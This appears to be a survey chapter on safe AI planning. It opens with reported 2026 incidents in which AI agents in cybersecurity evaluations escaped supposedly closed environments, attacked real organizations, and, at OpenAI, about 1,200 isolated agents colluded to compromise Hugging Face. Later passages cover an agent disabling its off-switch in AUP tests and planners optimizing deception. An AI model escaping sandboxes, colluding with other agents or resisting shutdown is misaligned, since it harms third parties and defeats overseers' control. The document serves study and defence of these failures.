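In 2026, AI agents in cybersecurity tests reached real systems outside environments that their developers believed were closed. The developers' reports do not describe formal action models of these environments. But the safety of the tests depended on the assumption that the agents could affect only what was inside, and a formal model would have needed the same assumption.

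Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which its Claude models had to break into a fictional target. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available without Anthropic or its evaluation partner knowing. In a review of 141,006 runs, Anthropic found six in which a model gained unauthorized access to real systems, affecting three organizations.

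Action closure was false because the agents could act on machines outside the exercise. Domain closure was also false, because one of the companies harmed was not a target, and the model had no information that the company existed when it took the harmful action.

Incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and four of the six were repeats of the same test. At that rate, a thousand runs without an incident would have been weak evidence that the environment was closed.

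Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, from January 2026. The first review had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, so its list of runs to check was incomplete. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

Anthropic also revised its explanation of why the models attacked real systems. In July it had written that the models believed these systems were part of a simulation. It now thinks that their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and that the models were reckless. For evaluators, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends telling a model that it should not access the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access, which is a claim about the environment that may be false rather than a rule for the agent.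 The post also mentions an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, but the evaluators there had deliberately given the model internet access, so the incident doesn't show a mistaken belief that the environment was closed.

Agents at OpenAI got around the restrictions placed on them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July its models reached the internet and compromised parts of its research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated independently. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files,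 and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The assumptions that the agents could not act outside their environments and could not influence one another both failed here. For any one agent, the other agents' actions are exogenous events. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone, so a proof or test that covered one agent at a time would have missed them.

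The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July, and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse over a thousand very long transcripts. They did not try to confirm OpenAI's report. According to that report, in late May an internal team had already seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who led the response to an earlier security incident in July did not know how significant this was.

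At least one similar case has occurred since. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that from 20 October 2026, agents in tests by the company Trajectory Labs got past network restrictions and probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organization. Trajectory Labs suspended its tests on 2 November. It identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI had not independently verified this.

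METR has also agreed to investigate the Anthropic incidents. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR may publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions. METR published a report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up research on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as separate from the investigation. Until METR reports on the incidents, the public account of them comes mainly from Anthropic.

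Anthropic now asks evaluators to verify an environment's configuration before every evaluation. This check would probably have caught Anthropic's own error, but it might not have prevented the incident at OpenAI, where agents exploited flaws in the software that was supposed to isolate them. Anthropic also asks evaluators to have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second closed environment. This test can show that an environment is not closed, but it can't prove that one is, because it covers only the escapes the model attempted.

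## Side effects that the model can represent

A complete and accurate model doesn't prevent side effects if the goal leaves out something that matters. Suppose `delete` requires only `log` and `key`, and someone asks the agent to get rid of the old log. The shortest plan, `request_key`, `delete`, achieves this goal without a backup, even though the model correctly predicts that the data will be lost. This loss is a side effect because the plan causes it but it isn't part of the goal.

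Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, suggest several reasons people write incomplete goals. They may not realise that a plan can cause a particular harm, they may not know which fluents the model has, or they may expect the planner to apply common sense as a colleague would. Someone who writes the model and the goal together is more likely to notice gaps in the goal. The problem may therefore grow as programs learn models from data and people write goals for models they have never examined.

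### Constraints on what a plan may disturb

The most direct remedy is to list the harms alongside the goal. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) does this with two constraints, dont-disturb and restore. In one example, a software agent has to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files.

The constraint dont-disturb(C) means that if C is true in the initial state, it must also be true after every action in the plan. If C contains variables, this applies to each instance separately. For the softbot, C is the condition that a file either still exists or has a backup on tape. The equivalent on the server is dont-disturb(`log` ∨ `copied`).

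This differs from a hard forbidden condition only if C is false at the start. The agent doesn't have to repair existing violations, as with the safety constraints in the 1998 PDDL manual. A set of dont-disturb constraints also can't be contradictory, because the empty plan satisfies them all.

Before adding an action to the plan, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. For `delete`, it finds that removing `log` violates the constraint if `copied` is false. It can then respond in four ways:

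- **Disavow:** if the effect was already true in the initial state, accept the action.
- **Confront:** if the effect occurs only under some condition, make that condition false first. For example, take the papers out of a briefcase before moving it.
- **Evade:** make another part of the constraint true, so that the effect does no harm.
- **Refuse:** reject the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

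On the server, the log exists at the start and `delete` always removes it, so only the last two responses, evasion and refusal, are available. In evasion, the agent adds `copy` to the plan to save the data. If it can't make a backup, it has to refuse the order, because dont-disturb takes priority over the goal.

The comparison is quick, but disavowal seems too permissive when a constraint contains "or". Suppose the server must have a backup or a log, and it starts with only the backup. The agent fetches the log from an archive, removes the backup (which is allowed, since the log now exists) and then deletes the log. Disavowal permits the last step because the log was missing at the start, even though it leaves the server with neither. Testing the whole constraint after each step would catch this.

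The weaker constraint, restore(C), applies only at the end of the plan, and the goal takes priority over it. If the agent could return its key, for example, restore(¬`key`) would make it do so after deleting the log. The planner first finds a plan for the goal and then adds steps to clean up. It may therefore choose an action whose side effects cannot be undone, even though a tidier action was available. Weld and Etzioni never saw this in the cases they examined, partly, they say, because most actions in software and kitchens are reversible.

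### Changed fluents, blocked goals and blocked policies

Constraints cover only the harms that someone thought to list. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines side effects for any STRIPS problem. Let I be the initial state, G the goal, and s the state after the plan.

- A fluent side effect is a fluent that is true in s but belongs to neither I nor G, or one that was true in I and is false in s.
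- A goal side effect on another agent is a goal that this agent could have achieved from I, using its own actions, but cannot achieve from s.
- A policy side effect is a goal that another agent's policy would have achieved from I but does not achieve from s. The agent may still have some other way to achieve it.

Blocking a goal also blocks every policy that would have achieved it, but a plan can block a policy without blocking its goal.

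Suppose an auditor may later want to read the log's contents. Either the original or a backup would be enough, but the auditor's script opens the original.

| Plan | Changes besides removing the log | Can the auditor read the data? | Does the script work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `request_key`, `delete` | `key` | no | no |
| `copy`, `request_key`, `delete` | `key`, `copied` | yes | no |

A planner that minimizes changed fluents chooses the first plan and destroys the data, because making a backup counts as an extra change. A planner that minimizes blocked goals chooses the second. The results differ because a count of changes doesn't account for which goals depend on each fluent. Changing one fluent may block many goals, and keeping a goal achievable may require further changes.

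To compare plans, Klassen and colleagues add up the weights of the goals or policies that each plan blocks. A goal-preserving plan has the lowest total for goals, and a policy-preserving plan has the lowest total for policies. If each weight is the probability that a particular agent will pursue a particular goal next, the goal-preserving plan is the least likely to block that agent. The weights can also represent how important it is to keep each option open.

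The main example is a robot truck that leaks oil into every grid cell it touches on its way to a factory. Animals can't enter oily cells. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, it blocks all three goals.

The truck can clean up to three cells. By cleaning some along its way, it lets the beaver reach the tree and the raccoon reach the fountain, though the raccoon has to change its planned route. This plan blocks one of the three goals and two of the three planned routes.

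### Turning side effects into costs

Many planners can already search for the lowest-cost plan, so Klassen and colleagues translate each criterion into action costs. For changed fluents, the translated problem has an extra action, `end`, which becomes applicable when the original goal holds and rules out further ordinary actions. The planner must then record every fluent outside the goal, at a cost of 0 if the fluent has its initial value and 1 if it has changed. In the server example, the plan without a backup costs 1 and the plan with one costs 2.

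For policies, the planner needs to know whether another agent's plan would still work. Regression answers this by calculating backwards what must hold before an action for a set of fluents φ to hold after it:

R(φ, a) = (φ \ Add(a)) ∪ Pre(a), provided that a deletes nothing in φ.

If the auditor's goal is `read`, and the script's single action requires `log` and adds `read`, regression gives {`log`}. After its own plan, the planner can record the policy as unharmed without a penalty only if `read` or `log` is true. Otherwise, the penalty is the policy's weight. If the script has several actions, the planner also accepts a state from which only the last few are needed to reach the goal.

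Preserving goals is harder because the planner has to find out whether any plan would still achieve them. In this translation, one action saves the state the acting agent has reached. The other agents then try to achieve their goals one at a time, and a reset action restores the saved state before each attempt. If the planner gives up on a goal instead of achieving it, the plan receives a penalty equal to that goal's weight. The planner therefore solves a separate planning problem for each of these goals, in addition to the acting agent's own problem.

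Klassen and colleagues prove that the optimal plan for each translated problem begins with a plan that minimizes the corresponding kind of side effect in the original problem.

### How the planners performed

They tested the translations on the wildlife problem and on adapted competition problems about air travel (zeno), robots that paint floor tiles (floortile) and warehouse hoists (storage). In the table, "fewest changes" means the planner that minimizes the number of changed fluents. All weights were 1.

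| Problem | Changed fluents: standard, fewest changes | Blocked policies: standard, fewest changes, policy-preserving | Blocked goals: standard, fewest changes, goal-preserving | Planning seconds: standard, goal-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wildlife | 17, 13 | 3, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 1 | 0.5, 38.0 |
| zeno-a | 7, 5 | 4, 4, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 23.3 |
| zeno-b | 5, 5 | 2, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.4, 24.6 |
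| zeno-c | 5, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.4, 26.3 |
| floortile-a | 6, 2 | 4, 3, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.5, 56.4 |
| floortile-b | 5, 1 | 4, 3, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.4, 54.6 |
| floortile-c | 5, 1 | 8, 5, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 97.2 |
| storage-a | 5, 5 | 5, 5, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.4, 14.1 |
| storage-b | 8, 5 | 4, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.4, 15.5 |
| storage-c | 14, 10 | 3, 3, 3 | 2, 0, 0 | 0.4, 16.2 |

Of the 52 policies in these problems, standard planning blocked 40, minimizing changes blocked 33, and policy-preserving planning blocked 11. There is less evidence on goals, because standard planning blocked no goals in seven of the ten problems. Klassen and colleagues present the experiments as a proof of concept and warn that the results depend heavily on the domain.

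On floortile-a, minimizing changes cut the number of changed fluents from 6 to 2 but blocked a goal that standard planning had left achievable. The domain rules in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* suggest how this can happen. No robot can stand on a painted tile. The painted tiles are part of the goal, so they don't count as changes, but the robot's final position does. A plan in which the robot finishes close to where it started therefore counts as making few changes, even if the robot and the fresh paint together trap another robot.

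Avoiding side effects always took at least ten times as long as standard planning. The goal-preserving translation needed a different planner, which may explain some of its extra time. On the wildlife problem, policy-preserving planning took 6.5 seconds, compared with 38 for goal-preserving planning, and blocked only one policy. A blocked goal always means a blocked policy, so the policy-preserving plan blocked at most one goal. The faster method therefore did just as well on this problem.

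The translation also gets slow when there are many objects. Adding two irrelevant duplicates of each object to storage-c raised the translation time from about 1 second to about 50.

### Penalties based on reachability

In reinforcement learning, agents learn from rewards, and a reward can be as incomplete as a goal. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent makes other states harder to reach. They compare the current state s with a baseline state s′, which represents how things would be without the agent's interference:

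d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

Here S is the set of all states, and R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x, from 0 (impossible) to 1. The penalty, relative reachability, is the average loss over all states x. An earlier measure depended only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline, so it penalized breaking a hundred vases no more than breaking one.

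Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use other rewards in place of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), starts with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could expect under function i, counting later rewards for less, if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximizes

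R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where R is now the main reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is above 1 in their experiments, the agent never finishes its task, because finishing ends every chance of auxiliary reward and the penalty outweighs the main reward of 1.

AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. If it penalized only losses, an agent about to be shut down could prevent the shutdown without a penalty, because staying on increases what it can achieve.

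Both methods depend on the choice of baseline, and each baseline can lead to bad behaviour.

| Baseline | What the agent compares the present with | Example of bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | how things were at the start | a robot takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it |
| Inaction | how things would be if it had never acted | a robot saves a vase from falling off a belt, collects its reward, then puts the vase back |
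| Stepwise inaction | how things would be if it had skipped only its last action | a robot leaves the front door open when it goes shopping, and the wind breaks a vase |

AUP uses the stepwise baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues found that both penalties avoided the first two problems when used with this baseline. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses the third, which comes from later work by Krakovna. If the penalty accounts for delayed effects, the robot is penalised for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't cancel the penalty. Lindner and colleagues conclude that nobody has found a baseline that encourages an agent to undo harm without also encouraging it to undo its task. They add that doing nothing is not always safe, since a self-driving car that stops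 steering on a motorway will probably crash.

Ignoring delayed effects causes a different error. In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, the agent shuts down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. The basic version of AUP failed this test. It compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step, after which the agent could still disable it. If the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent stays on, the penalty is 1, although disabling the switch gains the agent about 250 in discounted reward at their default settings. One remedy is to simulate several steps of doing nothing after each choice and compare the results.

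Relative reachability gives the agent no reason to back up the server's log. In this example, `delete` requires only `log` and `key`, the baseline is stepwise, and a state counts as reachable if the agent can ever get there. The table shows how many of the eight states each action makes unreachable.

| Plan | States lost at each step | Total | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| `request_key`, `delete` | 2, 3 | 5 | {key} |
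| `copy`, `request_key`, `delete` | 3, 1, 1 | 5 | {copied, key} |

The agent can initially reach six states, and under either plan it ends up in a state it can never leave. The total penalty is therefore the same whether or not the data survives. A backup reduces the penalty for the deletion, but making the backup incurs a penalty too, because no action in this model can undo it. AUP with random rewards for the eight states has the same weakness on average, at least before scaling and when the agent barely discounts the future. An auxiliary reward for keeping a copy of the data would fix this, but someone would have to think of including it.

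Turner and colleagues' experiments look more promising, since as few as five random reward functions were enough. But they used small grid worlds, where an action such as pushing a crate into a corner puts many states out of reach. On the server, losing the data puts no more states out of reach than deleting the log safely does.

Both penalties also measure only the agent's own abilities. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf, where the robot can still reach it but shorter agents can't. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) instead adds to the agent's reward an estimate of how well others will be able to do afterwards.

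*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces AUP's Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the agent is running. It uses conformal methods, which set a threshold from observed results to control how often errors occur, and so provides a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, even with limited data. This guarantee is useful for frequent mistakes that people can repair, but even a low rate permits the loss of an irreplaceable log.

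### Effects on what people believe

A plan can mislead people even if it leaves everything they need intact. If the agent moves the log to another folder, a colleague who looks in the old one may think the log is gone. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) uses its title term for changes to agents' knowledge or beliefs that the objective did not specify. An AI system may create false beliefs or leave people ignorant of something they used to know. Even a true belief can be harmful, as when an assistant tells someone during a pandemic that a shopping centre is open, and they go there and catch the disease.

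One experiment used a robot that cooked in a kitchen before a human used the kitchen. The human couldn't see inside closed cupboards or watch the robot work. The robot received extra reward based on how well the human could expect to do afterwards, given what the human had seen. The table compares this robot with one that ignored the human and one that assumed the human could see everything.

| Situation | Extra cost to the human: robot ignores them | Robot assumes they see everything | Robot allows for what they see |
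|---|---|---|---|
| The human needs the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| The human needs the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The human needs the dishes but looks in only one cupboard | never finishes | 0 | 0 |
| The robot can knock over a "Wet Floor" sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The robot can leave open a cupboard of expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The robot that allowed for what the human saw put everything back in its original cupboard, walked around the sign and closed the cupboard, which took only a few extra steps. But Klassen and colleagues wrote the possible human policies by hand for these tests, and a real robot would have to learn them. The method also doesn't represent beliefs explicitly. It avoids creating a false belief only if the belief would make the human do worse, so it doesn't prevent harmless deception.

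A planner can represent beliefs directly if the model has a fluent for each one, such as "Bob believes that the log exists". Klassen, Muise and McIlraith do this in *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*. They assign weights to the beliefs they would like agents to have, then translate these weighted preferences into action costs. In their largest problem, eight agents exchange secrets. A plan that only achieved the goal had 7 actions, while one that also promoted true beliefs had 32 and satisfied 60 of the 128 preferences. No plan could satisfy more than 64, because half the preferences contradict the other half.

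The same planner can also be told to prefer false beliefs, and in that problem it satisfied 52 of those preferences. A planner that represents beliefs can therefore optimize for deception as well as avoid it. Representing beliefs also has helpful uses. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) points out that people learn from watching a robot act, and proposes taking this into account to shorten the robot's explanations.

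### Whose goals count, and when

Preserving other agents' goals requires a list of those goals. Klassen and colleagues wrote the lists by hand for their 2022 experiments, though they suggest that programs could learn them from data. If the list includes the auditor's goals but not the legal department's, the planner may disrupt the legal department's work to help the auditor. Some goals don't deserve protection. If the list includes an intruder's goal of reading the log, a plan that keeps the intruder out gets a worse score.

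Even with a good list, a goal-preserving planner never refuses an order. It chooses the plan with the lowest score, however high that score is. A dont-disturb constraint is therefore better for a harm as serious as losing the only copy of the log. The planner can then use the scores to compare the plans that satisfy the constraint.

The scores also cover only what each agent could do immediately after the plan. If the nightly clean-up job deletes the backup a week later, the auditor still counts as unharmed. Because the planner resets the state before testing each goal, it can miss conflicts between goals. Two colleagues who each need the last free space on a disk both count as unharmed, although only one can have it.

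Klassen and colleagues assume that the other agents wait until the acting agent has finished. So a plan that removes the log for an hour and then puts it back has no side effects under any of the three definitions, even if someone needed the log during that hour. A dont-disturb constraint on `log` would rule this plan out. But if the other agents can act during the plan, the planner has to allow for their actions at every step, as in the games against the environment described earlier.

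Finally, none of these methods can account for a harm that the model has no fluents to describe, such as the breach of an unmodelled legal hold. Klassen and colleagues see an opportunity in learned models, which may have large vocabularies and could reveal effects that the person writing the goal never considered. This works only if the learning program keeps effects that are irrelevant to the task. The standard competition benchmarks don't test for this, because they assume the model's vocabulary and goals are complete.

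## Side effects that the model cannot represent

A planner can avoid a side effect only if its model predicts it. A model of the server can miss a side effect in two ways. It may have the right fluents but lack a connection between them, as when deleting the log also destroys a linked backup. Or it may have no fluent for the harm, as with the legal hold.

Researchers have tried marking gaps in the model, learning cautious models from past runs, asking people about harm, repairing the model after a surprise, and checking each step as it happens. These methods generally work better when the model lacks a connection than when it lacks a fluent.

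### Marking what the model may be missing

Garland and Lesh (2002), in *Plan Evaluation with Incomplete Action Descriptions*, let a modeller state which parts of an action's description are complete. They assume that every listed precondition and effect is real, but that others may be missing. The modeller can then add three kinds of statement about an action a and a fact x:

- DoesNotRelyOn(a, x): neither x nor its negation is a precondition of a.
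- DoesNotMakeTrue(a, x): a never makes x true.
- DoesNotMakeFalse(a, x): a never makes x false.

Like local closed-world statements about files, these statements replace one sweeping assumption with many small ones. Where a statement is missing, a plan may be at risk because an action might have an unlisted precondition that is false when the agent takes the action, or an unlisted effect that makes a fact false before the plan needs it. Two other kinds of risk arise only in plans that would fail if the model already listed every precondition and effect.

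The program finds the risks by working backwards through the plan and tracking the facts still needed. Suppose the goal is to remove the log and keep a backup, and the modeller has made no completeness statements.

| Plan | Needed facts that an action might destroy | Actions that might have unlisted preconditions |
|---|---|---|
| `copy`, `request_key`, `delete` | `copy`: `log`; `request_key`: `log`, `copied`; `delete`: `copied` | 3 |
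| `request_key`, `copy`, `delete` | `request_key`: `log`; `copy`: `log`, `key`; `delete`: `copied` | 3 |

Each plan has seven risks. If the agent copies the log before requesting the key, the request might empty the backup folder, as in the earlier example. If it requests the key first, copying the log might cancel the key. A modeller who knows that copying never affects keys can state this in the model, and the plan that requests the key first then has fewer risks.

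Both plans also carry the risk that `delete` destroys `copied`, which happens when the backup is a link. This analysis can therefore warn about a fault that a correct validator, planner and certificate checker would all miss. However, Garland and Lesh's program has an option to assume that an action never destroys its own listed preconditions unless the model lists that effect. That option removes the warning, because `copied` is a precondition of `delete`. The warning also disappears if the goal is only to remove the log, because nothing after the deletion then needs the backup.

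Garland and Lesh prove that a plan without risks works if the listed facts and the modeller's statements are true. They also identify critical risks, which mostly threaten conditions that the plan establishes only once. A plan with a critical risk fails in at least one complete model that fits all the modeller's statements. Most plans have some risks, so in practice the agent prefers the plan with the fewest. Finding the risks takes time proportional to the length of the plan times the number of facts.

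To test this preference, the researchers hid some preconditions and deletions from a planner and ran its plans in the full model. In the standard benchmarks, even small omissions made almost every plan fail, so they generated artificial problems instead.

| Decision | Plans | All plans that worked | Plans that worked in the tenth with the fewest risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of seven actions | 195,254 | 76.7% | 87.6% |
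| One of two actions at each of ten steps | 341,469 | 74.7% | 85.4% |

Choosing plans with few risks eliminated a little under half of the failures. The experiments measured only whether plans reached their goals, not what else the plans changed.

Counting risks gives a remote possibility the same weight as a likely one. In *Robust Planning with Incomplete Domain Models*, Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017) instead have the modeller list possible preconditions and effects and assign each a probability. With K such possibilities, there are 2ᴷ complete models, and a plan's robustness is the total probability of the models in which it works.

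Suppose there is a 20% chance that requesting a key empties the backup folder and, independently, a 10% chance that deleting the log destroys its backup. If the goal is to keep a backup, the plan `copy`, `request_key`, `delete` has a robustness of 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. Requesting the key first raises this to 90%, because the request can't destroy a backup that doesn't exist yet. Calculating robustness exactly is #P-complete, as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, so large problems need approximations.

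A robust plan doesn't make the forbidden state unreachable. In three of the four complete models here, some sequence of actions loses the data, and the plan with 90% robustness works in one of them. An effect that the modeller didn't list as possible implicitly has a probability of zero.

### Learning only what past runs support

Instead of asking a modeller what might be missing, a program can learn the model from past runs and allow only what they support. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, start from trajectories, which are records of successful runs with the complete state before and after every action. A state here is a set of assignments such as "the truck is at A". For each action a,

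∅ ⊆ pre(a) ⊆ ⋂ s,

⋃ (s′ \ s) ⊆ eff(a) ⊆ ⋂ s′,

where s and s′ range over the observed states before and after a. Like the sound model of Aineto and Scala, the cautious model takes the upper bound for the preconditions (everything that held each time) and the lower bound for the effects (every observed change).

In one example, a truck delivers a package among locations A, B and C. One trajectory has it drive from A to B, pick up the package, drive to C and unload it.

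| Action | Learned preconditions | Learned effect |
|---|---|---|
| drive from A to B | truck at A, package at B | truck at B |
| pick up at B | truck at B, package at B | package on truck |
| drive from B to C | truck at B, package on truck | truck at C |
| unload at C | truck at C, package on truck | package at C |

In the learned model, the truck can drive from A to B only if the package is at B, although the drive doesn't depend on the package. If another trajectory shows the truck making that trip with the package at C, the two starting states share only "truck at A", so the unnecessary precondition is removed.

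Every plan in the cautious model works in the real one. The learned preconditions include all the real ones, so the agent can perform each action in the plan. The model may lack an effect that never showed up as a change. In that case, the assignment was already true before the action in every trajectory, so it is also a learned precondition, and the missing effect changes nothing when the agent carries out the plan.

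The cautious planner may fail to find a plan that exists. To limit how often this happens, Stern and Juba assume that problems and their successful trajectories come from a fixed probability distribution. Let |A| be the number of actions, |X| the number of state variables, and d the largest number of values that a variable can have. It is enough to observe

m ≥ (2 ln d · |A| / ε) · (|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ))

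trajectories. With probability at least 1 − δ, the planner then solves at least a fraction 1 − ε of new solvable problems from the same distribution.

For the server with one log, setting ε and δ to 5% gives 825 trajectories. With 200 logs it gives about 4.6 million, because there are more actions and more variables. These numbers of trajectories are sufficient, but far fewer may be enough.

If the planner finds no plan, that is much weaker evidence. When a fraction μ of problems is solvable, the chance that a problem is solvable even though the planner found no plan can be as high as

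εμ / (1 − (1 − ε)μ).

With μ = 90% and ε = 5%, this is 31%. Reducing it to 1% on the small server would take about 37,000 trajectories.

Even that calculation doesn't apply to a forbidden state, because the trajectories come from people doing useful work and don't include losing the log. Suppose the real server checks for neither a backup nor a key, but its administrators always copy the log and request a key before deleting anything. However many of their trajectories the program learns from, its `delete` will require `log`, `copied` and `key`. The last two preconditions are the administrators' habits, which the server doesn't enforce, so the real server can reach the forbidden state even though the learned model can't.

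Those habits still protect the data if the agent follows the learned model. Suppose the trajectories record whether each backup is a link, and no backup ever is. The learned `delete` then requires that the backup isn't a link, although nobody has worked out why this matters. If the trajectories don't record links, the agent doesn't get this protection.

### Parameters, conditions and missing observations

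The number of trajectories grows so quickly partly because the program learns about each file separately. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) extends safe learning to actions with parameters, so that deleting one file provides evidence about deleting another. This inference is valid only if files with the same recorded facts behave alike. After deleting an ordinary log, the program draws a false conclusion about deleting a log whose only backup is an unrecorded link.

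Conditional effects are harder to learn. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction only in patients with a rare blood type. The paper proves that learning a useful safe model may take exponentially many observations when effects can depend on any combination of facts. Its algorithm, Conditional-SAM, therefore requires a limit on the number of conditions that can trigger an effect. It also assumes error-free observations of every state and, for each action, at most one set of conditions for each resulting fact.

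Suppose that in all the records, patients with both the rare blood type and asthma react to the medicine, and patients with neither don't. The program can't tell which trait is responsible, so it adds the precondition

reaction ∨ (¬blood ∧ ¬asthma) ∨ (blood ∧ asthma).

The model allows the medicine for patients who are already having the reaction, patients with neither trait, and patients with both. It predicts the reaction in patients with both traits, so a planner can avoid it. It rules the medicine out for patients with only one trait, because their outcome is uncertain. In most of the domains that Mordoch and colleagues tested, the learned models solved most of the test problems. But the safety proof no longer applies if the modeller sets the limit at one condition and the reaction requires two.

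*Learning Partially Observable Deterministic Action Models* (2014) presents SLAF, a method for runs in which the agent sees only part of each state. SLAF keeps a formula describing every combination of action model and current state that fits the observations so far. For models without conditional effects, it can do this in polynomial time if the agent's actions always succeed, or if the agent already knows the preconditions and can see when an action fails. Since SLAF discards only what the observations contradict, its formula could in principle support an over-approximation. But SLAF, like the other methods, learns only about facts that someone has already named.

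### Asking people about harm

People can often recognise a harm that they didn't think to model. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, use this ability to correct an agent after deployment. In their main example, a robot pushes a box across a room by the fastest route and dirties a rug on the way. The robot's model includes the time each move takes but no penalty for dirtying the rug.

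Their method leaves the robot's task model unchanged and learns a separate penalty for harm. The robot collects feedback, a statistical model predicts the penalty for situations the feedback didn't cover, and the robot plans again. The task has priority, but the robot may give up a limited amount of task performance, called the slack, to reduce harm. To find the smallest slack that avoids all harm, the program solves the task twice, once with every action and once without the harmful ones, and takes the difference in performance. If the fastest route takes 20 steps and the fastest route around the rug takes 24, the slack is 4, ignoring discounting.

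| Source of feedback | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | a person gives the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions | exact penalties are hard to give |
| Approval | a person approves or rejects randomly chosen actions | the robot can't tell mild harm from severe |
| Corrections | a person watches a run and replaces harmful actions | someone has to watch constantly |
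| Demonstrations | the robot treats any difference from a person's run as harmful | the robot learns nothing about places the person didn't go |
| Exploration | the robot tries actions and receives penalties | it can be dangerous outside a simulator |

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested these methods in simulations of box-pushing and a car that can splash pedestrians by driving fast through puddles. They used five versions of each problem on a 15 × 15 grid. Corrections needed the least feedback. Random queries and strict approval, in which the person rejects even mildly harmful actions, reduced harm substantially after 500 queries. Demonstrations were less reliable, even in large numbers.

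The experiment most relevant to a missing fluent removed the floor surface from the robot's state description, and the puddles and pedestrians from the car's. Learning became much less effective because the agent received different penalties for what looked like the same action. The server has the same problem if the model has no fluent for legal holds, because the legal department would reject one deletion and approve another that is identical in the model.

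Asking for approval has an advantage over learning from accidents because a person can reject a deletion before it happens. But the person has to be asked about that particular log, and randomly chosen queries may never include it. Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict their method to harms that are undesirable but not safety-critical. They note that avoiding safety-critical harms would have to take priority over the task.

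### Harm that builds up over a run

Some harms depend on the whole run rather than any single action. A passenger may tolerate one splash but not one at every puddle. On the server, each extra backup is harmless until the disk is full. Such harms are non-Markovian, meaning the current state and action don't determine them.

In *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues learn a small state machine that follows a run step by step, then labels it harmless, mildly harmful or severely harmful. The machine's internal states, called nodes, can keep a rough count of puddles or dirty patches of rug. The planner tracks the environment and the machine together and looks for a policy that stays within set limits on expected harm and lost task performance.

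In box-pushing, dirtying up to 25% of the rug counted as mild harm, and anything more as severe. After training on 75 runs, a machine with eight nodes correctly labelled 91.4% of 305 test runs, compared with 67% for one with four nodes. The next table shows how often harm occurred in 10,000 simulated runs when the agent could give up 20% of its task performance. "Earlier method" means the 2022 approach with a perfect model of the harm from single actions.

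| Problem | Original policy | Earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box-pushing, harm from single actions | 97% | 97% | 0% |
| Driving, harm from single actions | 100% | 100% | 0.05% |
| Box-pushing, severe harm over a run | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Driving, severe harm over a run | 100% | 99% | 0% |

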